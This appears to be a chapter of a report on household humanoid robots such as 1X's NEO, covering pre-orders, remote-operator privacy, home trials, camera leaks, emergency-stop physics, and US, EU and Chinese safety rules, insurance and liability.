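1X's early orders are weaker evidence of demand than they appear, because customers had to commit little money. According to heise online, 1X said it had sold out its first year's production of 10,000 robots in five days. Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit* gives the amount required to order. If all 10,000 orders were deposits of that size, buyers had put down $2 million towards robots worth $200 million. Some will cancel, especially if the first reviews are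 poor.

Reports during 2026 repeated 1X's plan to ship the first NEO orders that year. *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (eWeek, 2026) reported in April that NEO was due to start shipping that year. In May, heise online reported that the Hayward factory was making robots for research and for 1X's own use. *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (The Next Web, 2026) described the first shipments as still planned. By July, Mielnik (2026), in the Polish article *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected NEO to reach American homes only at the end of the year.

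Some headlines announced the arrival of home robots prematurely. In October 2026 the Russian technology magazine Computerra published *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* ("Humanoids have finally come to apartments, but with one awkward catch"). The article describes a product on sale and demonstrations for journalists, but no customer who had received a robot. Neither 1X nor a major news outlet appears to have reported a delivery to a paying customer by early December 2026.

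#### Who does the work

The catch in Computerra's headline is the human operator. The owner books what 1X calls an Expert session by choosing a task and a time in an app. At that time, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset remotely operates the robot to do the chore. The recording of the session then becomes training data.

According to Computerra, a 1X operator can connect to the robot only with the owner's permission and at the scheduled time. The owner can declare rooms off limits and have people blurred in the video. A ring of light on the robot's head shows when an operator is connected. But the first customers must accept that a 1X employee will see them and their homes. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said the company can't improve the product without owners' data.

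Independent reviewers mostly saw NEO working under an operator's control. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with the robot, which loaded a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from a refrigerator. An operator controlled it throughout, but it still took about five minutes to put three items in the dishwasher. When the hosts of *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, tried NEO, it had trouble balancing and failed to pick something up off the floor.

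A year of further work has followed these reviews. 1X has since said in a press release that a new model lets NEO generate and carry out actions in countless scenarios, but in July 2026 Vargas still thought the robot lacked reliable autonomy.

#### NEO near children

1X relies largely on NEO's build to protect children and pets. The robot weighs 30 kilograms, about half as much as competing humanoids, and has a soft body and cable-driven joints that move gently. When a standing robot falls, it releases energy roughly equal to its mass times gravity times the height of its center of mass. For NEO, that is about 30 × 9.8 × 0.84, or 250 joules, compared with about 500 for a robot of the same height and twice the weight. Padding spreads the impact, but a 13-kilogram suitcase falling two meters would release about the same energy as NEO. Brooks's advice to stay three meters away from walking humanoids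 would be hard to follow around NEO in a small kitchen.

At launch 1X also ruled out chores that involved anything hot, heavy or sharp. This prevents many severe mistakes but excludes cooking and much of the washing-up. 1X says NEO can lift more than twice its own weight, so the company has chosen to sell it with less strength than the hardware allows, as we would expect from the comparison between a kitten and a large trained animal.

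#### How it could go on sale so early

Sifted, which covers European startups, reported that investors and founders had thought that robots safe enough for messy homes were still years away. 1X could take orders anyway because its operators supply the skills the robots lack.

1X may also sell something much simpler. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, November 2026) described a NEO head without a body, which could sit on a mantelpiece and control devices around the house. It would be similar to Jibo but far better at conversation. If owners still used it after six months, that would suggest that earlier talking robots failed more because they lacked skill than because people weren't interested in them.

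### Trials with families in the house

Few companies have published results from homes where people were living. Figure rented its 30 test homes, so no residents had to put up with the robots. Weave's published figures come from a laundromat, and several Chinese companies plan to start with hotels.

Sunday's trial in 20 households is the best documented recent case, but it lasted only several weeks and covered only laundry. Nobody knows whether those families would still be using Memo in May, and the Karotz interviews suggest that people often stop using a robot after the first month. Use of Memo should decline less, because folding laundry is more useful than reading out the weather, which is what Karotz did.

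Academic researchers tried something closer to a general-purpose robot about a decade earlier. European engineers put a care robot called Hobbit into the homes of 18 older people for a total of 371 days, about three weeks each. It could pick things up off the floor, search for lost objects and play games, and the users decided what to ask of it. The trials showed a wide gap between what people expected and what the robot could do. Researchers who put a different prototype in the homes of seven older women concluded that there was no point in continuing a long trial without fixing faults as they appeared.

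Both projects ran into technical limits before they could learn much about acceptance, because people can hardly decide whether they want a robot in their lives when it gets stuck moving around their home.

Other evidence comes from people who already own robots that do one job. *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* examined how 24 people in private homes fitted machines such as robot vacuums and lawnmowers into their routines and stepped in when the machines broke down. After two decades of improvement, even these simple machines still need people to rescue them.

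### When the cameras leaked

Robot vacuums gained cameras for navigation, and some of their recordings reached strangers. In December 2022, *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation into images that test versions of a Roomba had taken in 2020, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent recordings to a contractor whose workers labeled objects in them to train the software, and some of those workers had posted pictures in private online groups. iRobot said the robots were development models never sold to the public and that the testers had agreed in writing to share video. Several testers later said they felt misled.

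The images leaked through people hired to prepare training data, without a break-in. A company that uses remote operators and trains on their recordings depends on the same kind of people and shows them much more of the home.

Other failures were security flaws. In 2024, strangers took control of several Ecovacs vacuums in American homes and shouted racist abuse at the owners through the robots' speakers. Researchers had already shown that someone nearby could hijack some of the company's robots over Bluetooth and access their cameras and microphones. In early 2026, a man who wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller found that his software could also access about 7,000 other robots in 24 countries, including their live video.

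If privacy concerns were what limited the adoption of robots with cameras, sales should have fallen after these reports. iRobot's sales did fall, but they were already falling before the reports came out.

| Year | iRobot's revenue | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.56 billion | – |
| 2022 | $1.18 billion | down 24% |
| 2023, after the report on the images | $0.89 billion | down 25% |
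| 2024 | $0.68 billion | down 23% |

The decline was almost as steep in the year before the investigation as in the year after. The usual explanation is that Chinese vacuums were cheaper and better. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Ecovacs's revenue rose by about 24% in the first half of 2025, soon after the hacking reports, but Chinese government subsidies for home appliances inflated that growth, and most Chinese buyers may never have heard of the American cases.

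These totals can't rule out a small effect. A proper test would compare sales of affected and unaffected models in the same shops, before and after the news, and nobody seems to have published one. Still, the whole market grew by about 11% in 2024, so any loss of trust wasn't large enough to stop people buying robots with cameras.

Buyers may react more strongly to a security breach in a humanoid robot than they did to breaches in robot vacuums. A vacuum's camera captures ankles and the undersides of furniture, whereas a humanoid's captures what a person would see, including letters on a desk. An intruder who took over a vacuum could insult its owner, but one who took over NEO would also control its hands. Buyers have not yet had to react to an incident of that kind, and their response to a leaked photograph may not predict how they would.

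### A stranger's hands and a stranger's eyes

A remote operator makes an unskilled robot useful from the first day. This solves the problem that made Jibo fail, which was that its owners had little use for it. Operators also supply the demonstrations that robots need before they can work alone. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, 1X would collect that many hours of work in real homes each week and would need about 250 full-time operators. Physical Intelligence's general model started from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which 1X's customers could match within a couple of months at that rate.

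Computerra compares this with Tesla, whose customers paid for early access to an unfinished driving system that learned from their journeys. The comparison is too favorable to the robot in one respect, because Tesla's drivers did not have a company employee watching them at home.

The protections that 1X offers reduce this intrusion, but each of them also takes something away.

| Protection | What it guards against | What it takes away |
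|---|---|---|
| Owner approves and schedules each session | An operator watching unexpectedly | Help when the robot gets into trouble at another time |
| Rooms that the robot may not enter | Video of bedrooms and bathrooms | Making beds and collecting laundry there |
| Blurring people in the video | An operator identifying or staring at someone | A clear view of what a child is about to do |
| Light ring during sessions | People not knowing that someone is watching | Little, but it helps only those who know what it means |

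Owners who care most about privacy would close off the bedroom, blur family members and book few sessions, so their robots would do the fewest chores and provide the least training data. Owners who don't mind being watched would get more work out of the same machine, and the company would learn mainly from homes like theirs.

Some people may accept a remote operator more readily than others. When nine people with physical disabilities tried a household robot in a simulated home, they preferred it to act on its own, as the American survey respondents did, but accepted remote control for some tasks. They did not want it to help with personal care. People who already have paid carers coming in may see a remote operator as one more helper, perhaps less intrusive than a visitor, while a healthy couple who want their laundry folded would be letting a stranger into their home for the first time.

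Cost also limits how long a company can rely on operators. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, $499 a month would pay for only about 25 hours of an operator's time, or 50 minutes a day, even if the robot cost nothing to build. A family that scheduled two hours of chores every day would lose the company money. 1X therefore needs NEO to take over most of the work fairly soon, both to control costs and to reassure people about privacy.

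Renters will show whether people keep accepting the bargain, because a renter who tires of the robot or its operators can return it and stop paying, while a buyer who has paid $20,000 may put a disappointing robot away without telling anyone. 1X plans to deliver to buyers before renters, so the first six-month rental commitments will probably end around mid-2027 or later. Most Karotz users had also stopped using their robots by about six months.

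## Rules, standards and liability for household robots

1X took orders for NEO without asking any American regulator for permission. American law mostly deals with household products after they have hurt someone, so it has more effect on what makers pay for bad robots than on when the first ones go on sale. Europe will be stricter from January 2027, and China may be from about 2028.

### Permission before sale and payment after harm

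A company must convince a regulator before it can sell a new medicine, and driverless-taxi permits work in much the same way. Such a rule can hold back even a perfect product. A company that makes ladders or toasters decides for itself when they are ready to sell. If these products injure people, officials can press for a recall and the injured can sue.

Recalls and lawsuits can still delay a product, because a company that expects to pay for injuries may wait until its robot is safer. But a startup that may run out of money next year has much less reason to wait than a large appliance maker with a brand and billions of dollars to lose.

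Regulation would clearly set the arrival date if a robot could do the work and had willing buyers but the law kept it off the market. Waymo's driverless cars were in roughly that position in New York. The closest case among home robots is Sony's robot dog, Aibo. Sony launched Aibo in the United States in 2018 but did not sell it in Illinois, because the dog recognizes faces and Illinois restricts the collection of face scans. Sony could have sold a version without face recognition, so even this law restricted one feature rather than robots in general.

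### The United States: recalls and lawsuits

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates most household goods, does not approve products before sale. If a company learns of a defect that could seriously hurt people, it must report it within 24 hours. The commission then usually negotiates a recall, and it can go to court if the company refuses. It can also write mandatory safety rules, but it must by law rely on the industry's voluntary standards where these work well enough. A federal rule for humanoids would therefore probably take years.

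Peloton's Tread+ treadmill is an example of how regulators handle a home machine that can injure a child. Peloton began selling it in 2018. By March 2021 the company had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects pulled under the back of the machine, and one child had died. In April the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission told families with small children or pets to stop using it. Peloton objected, then recalled about 125,000 treadmills less than three weeks later. In 2023 it agreed to pay just over $19 million, mostly for reporting the danger too late.

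A robot company would find it harder to claim it didn't know about a problem, because its robots send it recordings of what they do. A recall would also be a bigger threat to it than a fine. If 1X had to refund its first 10,000 orders in full, it would owe about ten times the fine Peloton paid. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission may be less of a threat than it was, since the president removed three of its five commissioners in 2025.

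State law governs lawsuits over injuries. In most states, an injured person can win without proving that the maker was careless, as long as a defect in the product caused the harm. Visitors and neighbors can sue on this basis, as well as the buyer.

Deciding what counts as a defect is hard when a robot has learned its behavior. In design defect cases, courts in many states ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. If another company's robot scalded a child while carrying soup, the child's lawyer would cite 1X's ban on its robot handling anything hot as evidence that a safer design was reasonable. The most cautious company may therefore set the standard by which juries judge the others.

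Privacy law affects daily use more. Under the Illinois law, a company needs written consent before it scans a face, and people can sue for $1,000 for each careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. A family can consent for itself, but a babysitter would have to consent separately. California and several other states also forbid recording a private conversation unless everyone in it agrees. A company can meet these rules by processing sound inside the robot and leaving out face recognition.

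Congress has shown more interest in where humanoid robots come from than in what they do at home. The proposed American Security Robotics Act, for example, would stop federal agencies from buying ground robots, including humanoids, from companies tied to China, but it would not affect purchases by families. No state appears to have passed a law requiring approval for a household robot.

### Europe: paperwork before sale

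European law has more bearing on the date of first sale, and its own dates have moved.

| Law | What it means for a household robot | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers report security holes that attackers are using; later, they must design securely and supply security updates | Reports from 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers pay for harm from defects, including faulty software | National laws due by 9 December 2026, for products put on the market after that date |
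| Machinery Regulation | Makers assess and document safety before sale | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses such as emotion recognition | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act duties for machines | Similar duties, moved into machinery law | Due by 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers, notes that the regulation takes effect with no transition period. A robot that goes on the market after 20 January 2027 has to meet the new rules even if the company sold an identical one the week before.

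For most machines, the maker does the safety assessment itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. An outside body has to check certain riskier products, including machines in which a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A robot that folds shirts with a neural network but uses conventional sensors and code to stop for people could probably avoid the outside check. The safety filter that Tsai and colleagues describe, which judges whether an arm is carrying water or a dry sponge, might need to be checked. It is unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

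Some household robots may also fall outside this legal definition of a machine. The regulation excludes household appliances already covered by Europe's electrical or radio-equipment rules, such as washing machines, and a company might argue that a laundry robot is an appliance too. That argument looks weak for a humanoid, because the EU accepted the international standard for personal care robots as a way to comply with the old machinery law.

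#### Two years without the AI rules

Under the original AI Act, a robot with an AI safety component could have faced two sets of checks, one under that act and one under machinery law. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, explains that the amendment removed the overlap by moving machinery into a part of the act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. A manufacturer should now need only one assessment, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a French analysis.

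The European Commission must write the AI duties into machinery law by August 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amending law, these duties include quality management, log storage, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until then, makers may follow standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

Trade unionists object to this gap in the rules. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a worker and leaves no record of why. They argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. A parent whose child was knocked over by a household robot would have the same difficulty establishing the cause. But the gap removes obstacles to sale, so it can hardly delay the robots'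 arrival.

A companion robot that reads its owner's emotions could still face AI Act duties, because emotion recognition is on the act's own list of high-risk uses. A robot that only does the dishes would not be affected. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules on listed uses start to apply.

#### Who pays for what a robot learns

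The new Product Liability Directive makes a company liable for defects that arise after sale from its software updates or the robot's continued learning, as long as these are under its control. Under the old rules, a maker could often avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. If an update to a fleet's shared model makes the robots better at laundry but also makes them move too fast near stairs, the company that sent it out is now liable for the resulting falls.

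Injured people will also find it easier to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume the robot defective if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. A robot's own recordings would often settle the matter, so a company that deleted them to protect its customers' privacy could weaken its defense.

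Levine wants companies to release robots that learn on the job. These rules allow companies to sell such robots but raise the expected cost of doing so. The chores he would start with carry little liability risk under the directive, since a badly folded shirt would not be worth a claim.

1X started in Norway, but its first customers are American. Having its factory in California may explain this as well as any regulation does. A European launch in 2027 would be the first good test of whether the Machinery Regulation delays a humanoid that Americans can already buy.

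### China: nine standards, not yet written

On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026), like much of the foreign coverage, focused on emotional dependence, although most of the plan covers other subjects.

Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), a report in Chinese, lists the intended contents:

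- A robot would keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- The user would have to confirm intimate physical contact.
- One control would switch off the robot's emotional mode, and the robot could not encourage users to become dependent on it.
- The company would need informed consent to use data, and the robot would protect people automatically in private settings. The company would also have to encrypt biometric data, delete stored data within set times and erase everything when the robot is scrapped.
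- Each robot would carry an identifier that nobody can alter, so that officials can trace responsibility.

From 3 to 9 December, the ministry sought comment on a plan to write this standard, which does not exist yet. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026) gives a development time of 18 months, which would mean the middle of 2028. This is an ordinary development time for a standard, but the source is an automated news summary and so is weak evidence for the date.

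The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft China's rules for humanoid robots, as Stan (2026) reported in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*. They know what is feasible, but they also benefit from rules that they can meet and smaller rivals cannot.

The emotional rules are relevant to products such as UBTech's U1, a lifelike companion that the company says recognizes more than 20 emotions, but matter little for a machine like Memo, which folds clothes and looks nothing like a person. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reported more than 13,361 pre-orders for the U1 by early July, over ten times as many as all the full-size humanoids UBTech sold in 2025. The cheapest version costs 119,800 yuan, about $17,600. Two industry bodies had issued a voluntary code for such robots a few days earlier, but no binding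 ethics standard existed.

Requiring consent to contact could cause problems for care robots. If "intimate" contact includes lifting a frail man out of the bath, the robot will have to ask him every time, and a person with dementia may not be able to answer. The ministry has not published a detailed definition of "intimate".

The data rules would affect the flywheel more, because a company can't train later models on recordings it has had to delete. Stan reports that the ministry plans eight other mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on data recording. Its drafters will presumably want robots to keep enough data to explain an accident, so they will have to decide how long robots should keep recordings made in private rooms such as bedrooms.

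For robots that do chores, the standards on mechanical and electrical safety matter most. Chinese law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard, so in time these standards could block sales, as a missing permit blocked Waymo in Boston. An official at the ministry expects Chinese companies to make over 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026). Few of them will do housework, but most will be in use before the standards take effect.

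On 30 November, China's science ministry issued separate ethics guidelines for robot research, asking developers to build in ways for a person to suspend or end a robot's actions (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). This is difficult with a two-legged robot, which can fall if its power is cut.

### Why a robot on legs cannot simply be switched off

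If a factory machine is about to crush someone's hand, a person can press a red button that cuts power to the motors. This works because the machine is safest without power. When the current stops, springs clamp brakes onto the joints of an industrial arm, and a robot on a wheeled base stays where it is.

Cutting power to a two-legged robot does not put it in a safe state, because the robot falls over. It stays upright as a person does, by constantly making small corrections at the ankles and hips.

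A rough calculation shows how fast. Treat the robot as a mass at height L on a stiff pole, leaning by a small angle θ₀ when the power goes. The lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(L/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The time to reach the floor is about

t = √(L/g) × ln(3.3/θ₀), with θ₀ in radians.

NEO's center of mass is about 0.84 meters up, which gives its fall a time constant, √(L/g), of 0.29 seconds. If its legs stayed rigid, the robot would hit the floor about 1.5 seconds after starting from a one-degree lean. Real knees fold, so it would fall faster. If the legs gave way completely, the body would drop in about 0.4 seconds. A robot 1.68 meters tall could land anywhere within that distance of its feet, an area of almost nine square meters, or most of the floor of a small kitchen. The person who pressed the button is probably standing within that area.

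Engineers can instead keep the power on while the robot sits down or crouches, and cut it afterwards. Standards for industrial machines already allow this kind of controlled stop, and so does European machinery law. Under that law, an emergency stop must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements.

People most need an emergency stop when the robot's control system has gone wrong. But sitting down takes a second or two of working sensors, motors and balance software, so a robot cannot be relied on to sit if its balance software has failed. The industrial humanoid that came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds had lost its communication link, but its balance was still working.

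Each way around the problem has a drawback. Sunday put Memo on wheels, so it can't climb stairs. 1X made NEO light and soft, which lessens the harm from a fall but limits what the robot can safely carry. A company could add a second, independent controller that only lowers the robot to the floor, but this would require extra hardware and another system to certify.

Wheels do not completely solve the problem either. If a robot develops a fault while helping an old woman out of a chair, it cannot safely let go, and it may hurt her if it freezes halfway. For tasks like this, the safe response to a fault depends on what the robot is doing at the time.

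### The standards that exist and the one that does not

ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots (which do tasks such as fetching things), physical assistant robots (which help people move) and person carriers. It does not cover medical devices, toys or industrial robots.

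A manufacturer using ISO 13482 first identifies the ways its robot could hurt someone. The standard lists many hazards, including batteries, collisions, instability, unexpected starts and wrong decisions by the robot. The manufacturer then reduces each risk, preferably by changing the design, otherwise with safeguards such as speed limits and protective stops, and lastly with warnings. It also has to show that the control systems behind those safeguards are reliable enough, and check the result. Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that turns into a wheelchair, was the first product certified to the standard.

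The standard provides a method more than a pass mark. For most hazards, the maker judges how much risk remains and whether that is acceptable, so two companies could reach different answers for the same robot. The committee also wrote the standard before robots ran on large neural networks. A maker can assess the hazard of "wrong decisions" for a robot with a dozen programmed behaviors, but nobody can list in advance the decisions of a robot that will attempt any chore its owner describes.

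ISO 25785-1, which a committee is still drafting, is meant to cover robots that must balance on legs or wheels. Its working title limits it to industrial robots, so even the finished standard would not directly cover a humanoid in a home, though home robot makers would surely borrow from it.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, wrote that the rules for humanoids working without fences were nowhere near ready, although companies expected to deploy such robots within 18 months. He quoted Erikk Cass of iMerit, who put humanoids about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems that collect and learn from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells data services to companies that build such systems. A more neutral source, Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots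 in Everyday Life*, found that safety standards lagged behind the technology and that researchers paid them less attention than physical safety.

The gap matters most in Europe. A company that follows a standard the EU has officially accepted is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Without one, the company has to show how it meets each requirement, and an outside assessor has no agreed criteria for checking the robot. Wheeled household robots can rely on ISO 13482 for much of this, even if its acceptance has to be renewed under the new regulation, but legged robots can rely on it less. If standards delay anything in Europe, they will probably delay humanoids like NEO more than wheeled robots like Memo.

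### Terms set by insurers and courts

Insurers can set conditions for household robots where no regulator does. Many American home insurers already refuse to cover trampolines or certain breeds of dog, or charge more for them. They could treat robots the same way, for example by covering a robot only if it has a safety certificate or is kept away from the stove.

An insurer would find it difficult to price the risk of a robot with a short safety record, as the 3/n rule shows. Suppose each serious injury costs $1 million. At the earlier illustrative target of one per 10 million hours, a robot that works four hours a day would cause an average of about $146 in injury costs a year, which is cheap to insure. But the insurer does not know that the robot meets the target. If 100 robots have run for a year without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as 3 injuries per 100 robot-years,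 and the expected cost as high as $30,000 per robot per year, more than the price of a NEO. If 10,000 robots have run for a year without an injury, that upper limit falls to $300.

No insurer would charge the full $30,000, because it would also consider the robot's weight, its speed and the record of similar machines. A company with rich investors can also bear the risk itself. But the calculation suggests why insurance might be expensive or full of exclusions for the first few thousand robots and ordinary soon afterwards. Light machines that do harmless chores have an advantage, because an insurer doesn't have to wait for data to set a limit on the damage they could do.

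Some insurers are starting to adjust their policies for AI and robots, though little of the evidence concerns homes. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude claims related to AI from commercial policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A robot maker whose liability policy contained one might have to argue that a model producing arm movements is not generative AI. In China, insurers began selling policies for humanoids in 2025. These cover damage to the machine and injury to other people, and are aimed mainly at businesses. No large home insurer appears to have published terms for general-purpose household robots.

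In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using its driver-assistance system had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver but still held Tesla responsible for the rest. A robot maker therefore can't count on its warnings to protect it from liability if an owner ignores them and tells the robot to watch a baby.

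In November 2025 the former head of product safety at Figure, which makes humanoid robots, sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Whoever is right, the case shows other companies that an engineer's internal warning can become public evidence long before a robot injures a customer.

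### Do missing rules speed sales or slow them?

Some evidence suggests that the absence of rules has helped companies sell early. UBTech collected over 13,000 pre-orders for a companion robot that did not have to meet any binding ethics standard, and 1X opened orders for a humanoid, a type of robot that has no finished safety standard. Neither company could have done so as quickly if a regulator had first had to define a safe humanoid.

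The opposing argument is that careful companies and buyers hold back when nobody has defined "safe". eWeek's *China Proposes 100+ Humanoid Robot Standards by 2028* (2026) suggested that China's planned standards could make the machines easier to test, compare and deploy at scale. UBTech described an earlier set of Chinese standards as a way to help the industry mature faster, according to Humanoid Guide's *China Unveils National Humanoid Robot Standard System*. Market participants quoted there expected standards to favor the companies able to meet them, so a leading firm would welcome standards even if they attracted no new buyers.

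Hoverboards, the two-wheeled boards that became a craze in 2015, offer some support to both sides. Companies sold them in huge numbers with no specific safety standard, and some caught fire. Within weeks, airlines had banned them and Amazon had begun asking sellers for proof of safety. A fire-safety standard followed in early 2016, the Consumer Product Safety Commission told companies to meet it, and that July companies recalled about 500,000 boards. The lack of rules let companies start selling sooner, but retailers and airlines then stopped the trade faster than any law did, and the new standard gave them a reason to resume it.

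That standard took only months because the hazard was simple, an overheating battery that a laboratory can test for in an afternoon. Nobody has an equally quick test for whether a robot will step on a crawling child, so if an accident frightened retailers away from humanoids, they could take much longer to return.

Companies' own explanations for waiting are the most direct evidence of whether rules delay household robots, and they differ. Sunday's reason for holding Memo back is unrelated to rules. Agility, however, wants an outside check on injury risk before its humanoids enter homes. That check would need an agreed method, so the lack of a standard probably causes part of Agility's delay, along with robots that still fall over.
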